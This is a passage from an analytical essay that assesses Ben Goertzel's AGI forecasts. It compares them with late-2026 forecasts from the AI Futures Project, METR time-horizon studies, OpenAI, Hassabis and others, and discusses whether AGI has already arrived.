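But a void forecast doesn't count in Goertzel's favor, and this one was very hard to refute. "Really, really try" doesn't specify how much money or how many people, so after any failure he could have said that the effort should have been greater. He was also inconsistent about how much effort was necessary. The talk's title suggests an enormous effort, yet he also wrote that finding out whether his design was adequate would not take Manhattan Project-scale funding.

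A conditional forecast also leaves out something that listeners need, the chance that the condition will hold. The overall probability is

P(AGI) = P(AGI | effort) × P(effort) + P(AGI | no effort) × P(no effort)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that in 2006 the chance of AGI within ten years was 80% with a great effort and 1% without, and that the chance of such an effort was 10%. The overall chance would then be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 9%. A speaker could honestly give a talk about AGI in ten years while believing there was about a 91% chance it would not happen.

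The claim may still get a partial test, because Goertzel says that humanity is trying now. If the effort began with ChatGPT in late 2022, the ten years end in late 2032, which is also the late end of his current range. If there is no AGI by then, the old claim will look wrong, because people will have tried for ten years. AGI by then would support the claim only weakly, since researchers in 2022 started with far better computers and methods than anyone had in 2006.

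The roadmap was more clearly wrong, because it gave specific years and people did work on the project. Poor funding may explain some of the delay, but a forecaster who knows that funding is uncertain can choose later dates.

### Money, optimism and the wider field

Goertzel's forecasts have often come with a request for money. The Real AI Institute announced its date in an appeal for donations. The New Atlantis reports that he ended his 2009 talk by saying that the singularity needed money and C++ programmers. He now heads SingularityNET and tells interviewers that he expects to beat the big companies to AGI. An early date makes these projects more attractive to donors and investors.

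This is a reason to discount his dates, though it doesn't show bad faith. Someone who sincerely thinks AGI is near has good reason to start an AGI project and raise money for it. Goertzel has also published evidence that hurt his own case for funding. He and his colleagues reported that most AGI experts saw little benefit in a massive funding increase, and argued that the experts were probably sincere because they would have gained from one. The same argument supports Goertzel's sincerity, though a little less strongly, because several respondents recommended modest grants for a variety of groups, which would have suited OpenCog very well.

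Ordinary optimism about one's own work may matter more. Armstrong and colleagues note that project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved. Goertzel was directly involved in nearly everything he put a date on before 2023, and he missed every one of those dates that anyone can check.

In 2010 Goertzel argued that his case for early AGI did not depend on OpenCog. This was a change from 2001, when he saw no evidence that anyone else had a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind. The newer position is sounder, and it means that OpenCog's delays are fairly weak evidence about when somebody else will succeed.

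His judgement of the field was much better. The same 2001 article quotes rough estimates by Peter Voss which imply that only one AI researcher in 625 believed in general intelligence, thought it achievable before long, worked on it directly and had the right concepts. Goertzel spent his career on the idea anyway, and helped to name it and set up a conference on it. In 2007 he said that one exciting announcement of a moderate breakthrough would bring people rushing into AGI and make the field grow explosively, which is roughly what happened after ChatGPT.

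If human-level AGI arrives in 2029, his date of 2016 will have been 13 years too early, while the academics who said "more than 50 years" in 2006 will have been at least 27 years too late. This comparison assumes that AGI arrives in 2029, so it can't be evidence for that date.

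## How his dates compare with other forecasts in late 2026

In March 2024, when Goertzel spoke in Panama, 2029 was an early date for human-level AGI. By late 2026 several prominent forecasters gave similar dates, and some expected more powerful AI sooner.

A survey from nine months after the talk covered more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, the AI writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Goertzel expects AI to do this before it reaches AGI. Anyone who accepted both his order and the survey's median would have put AGI after about 2054.

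Some heads of AI companies were already as optimistic as Goertzel. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, as Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

### Dates and definitions

Forecasters' dates refer to different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has two main milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

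OpenAI has set itself an easier goal than human-level AGI. It aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, and said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was making strong progress.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI much as Goertzel does, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He would test for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would address the problem Goertzel raises, that it is hard to tell whether an LLM has gone beyond its training data. But it is a very high bar for human-level AI, since almost no human would pass. An LLM might also fail simply because much less had been written by 1911.

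| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Goertzel | About May 2026 | Human-level AGI, able to generalise beyond its training about as well as people can | 2029; perhaps 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | About late 2028 to late 2029 |
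| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | 2026 | AI improves itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of computing power | 10–20% within three years |

Most of the people in the table work at AI companies or study AI progress full time, and such people tend to give early dates, so the table is not a representative sample of opinion. Patel's forecast comes from a round-up in *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who also says there are many sceptics.

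The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much. On that condition, the group is more aggressive than Goertzel. An AI that beat top experts at virtually every task would have to make inventive leaps, because the best scientists make them, so it would also be a human-level AGI. When one event guarantees another, the second must be at least as likely by any given date:

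P(human-level AGI before 2028) ≥ P(top-expert-dominating AI before 2028) = 35–65%

Goertzel could object that "virtually" allows exceptions, which might include inventive leaps. He made much the same complaint about counting a system as AGI because it can do 95% of jobs.

The inequality doesn't hold for a superhuman AI researcher. A company might replace its staff with an AI that is extremely good at recombining known methods but useless at much else. Goertzel would not have to call that AGI, so someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI in 2029 without contradiction.

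Even so, differences in definition explain less of the spread among these dates than one might expect. Lifland and colleagues forecast two very different events and still gave a substantial chance that both would happen by the end of 2027. Forecasters also disagree about the same event. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree widely about rapid self-improvement.

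The definitions matter most to people who expect slow progress after the first milestone. If AI researchers quickly build much better AI, all these events happen within a year or two of one another, so it matters little which one a forecaster chose. If a shortage of computing power for experiments slows them down, the events could be many years apart. Goertzel expects significantly superhuman AI within six to 12 months of human-level AI, so the exact definition matters little for his forecast.

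### The evidence that moved the forecasters

The biggest influence on the AI Futures Project was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of a single company that draws on unusual access to its internal information. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

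Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times faster, which fits attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). This surprised them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines hadn't changed much. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November, all three thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

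They reached that year in several ways. Extending the recent rate at which AI has gained "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that researchers say they get from AI gave mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a realistic speed-up for May 2026.

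Most of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, so they do not provide independent confirmation. METR's range is also wide. If the true overall speed-up is 1.3 and AI's share is still 80%, AI has made progress only about 1.23 times faster, roughly what Lifland and colleagues assumed for May. Outsiders cannot check the assessment properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks people should have shortened their timelines months earlier on evidence they already had, but worries that some are now overreacting.

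METR's other November publication is about what public models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In the usual form of the calculation, the chance that a model succeeds is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

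where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part, which lies above 30 minutes.

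The horizon's length is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, an untested bias that could distort the doubling time.

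Test tasks are also tidier than real work, and OpenAI's measurements give some idea of how much this matters. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up to the September report with the same main title, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help, grouped by the time a person would need. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

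These rates are much lower than METR's 27 hours would suggest. If the two bands represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives OpenAI's agents a horizon of around 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The table extends both trends to tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours.

| | METR's test tasks | OpenAI's research tasks |
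|---|---|---|
| Horizon in autumn 2026 | Up to 27 hours | About 2.2 hours |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | About 5 months |
| Horizon reaches a working month | About September 2027 | About May 2029 |

The right-hand column is rough because it comes from four percentages, and OpenAI's researchers may give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve. But the gap between the columns is about as large as the gap between the AI Futures Project's date and Goertzel's. A forecaster could favor 2027 or 2029 depending on whether they expect AI's performance on tests to carry over to ordinary work soon or after a year or two.

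A month-long horizon wouldn't amount to AGI by Goertzel's standard, because the tasks need not involve any leap beyond training. METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but they can't get such quick feedback on whether a research direction is promising. These results weakly support Goertzel's complaint that LLMs lack creativity.

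All of this evidence comes from LLM-based agents, not from Hyperon, Goertzel's own architecture. It makes his date more believable but makes Hyperon less likely to reach human-level AGI first.

### Who had been too slow

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. The general public underestimated it the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, though not by much. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

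The largest errors were in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd, a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel, LEAP, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The surveyed researchers who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2054 were off by about 28 years. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

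Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now, even though it has advanced quickly on tests.

In January 2026, Goertzel predicted that AI might help with a Millennium Prize problem, and in September an OpenAI model solved the one on fluid flow with a computer-checked proof. He hedged that prediction and made it late, after a year of rapid progress, but it was far better than the median researcher's. As the head of an AI organisation, he belongs with the company leaders, whose forecasts Todd found slightly too optimistic. If his three-year forecast slipped in the same proportion as their six-month ones, AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2035.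 However, Todd's rule comes from forecasts over much shorter periods, so it may not apply to Goertzel's.

In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best AI model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but her January guess now looks quite good, and better than she thought in March.

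### Has AGI already arrived?

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman would say that all these forecast dates are too late. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, declared on 6 September that AGI had arrived. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Brockman was more cautious. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

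The AGI Society made the same point about both men, then assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 results, it listed impressive but uneven scores: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities proposed as signs of general intelligence.

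The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The solution is good evidence of how far AI has come, but it doesn't show that Astra is an AGI.

With a loose enough definition, AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but not very capable. He and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI was already here, because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Disagreement over whether AGI has already arrived is almost entirely about the definition, unlike disagreement over whether it will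 arrive in 2027 or 2029.

Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. Forrester accuses independent critics of redefining AGI as something closer to superintelligence, but the charge doesn't fit Goertzel well, because he was already saying in 2023 that an LLM might pass the Turing test without being AGI. He does have an interest in whether Astra is an AGI. If it is, OpenAI has beaten him to it, and AGI arrived about six months before the earliest date he gave in Panama.
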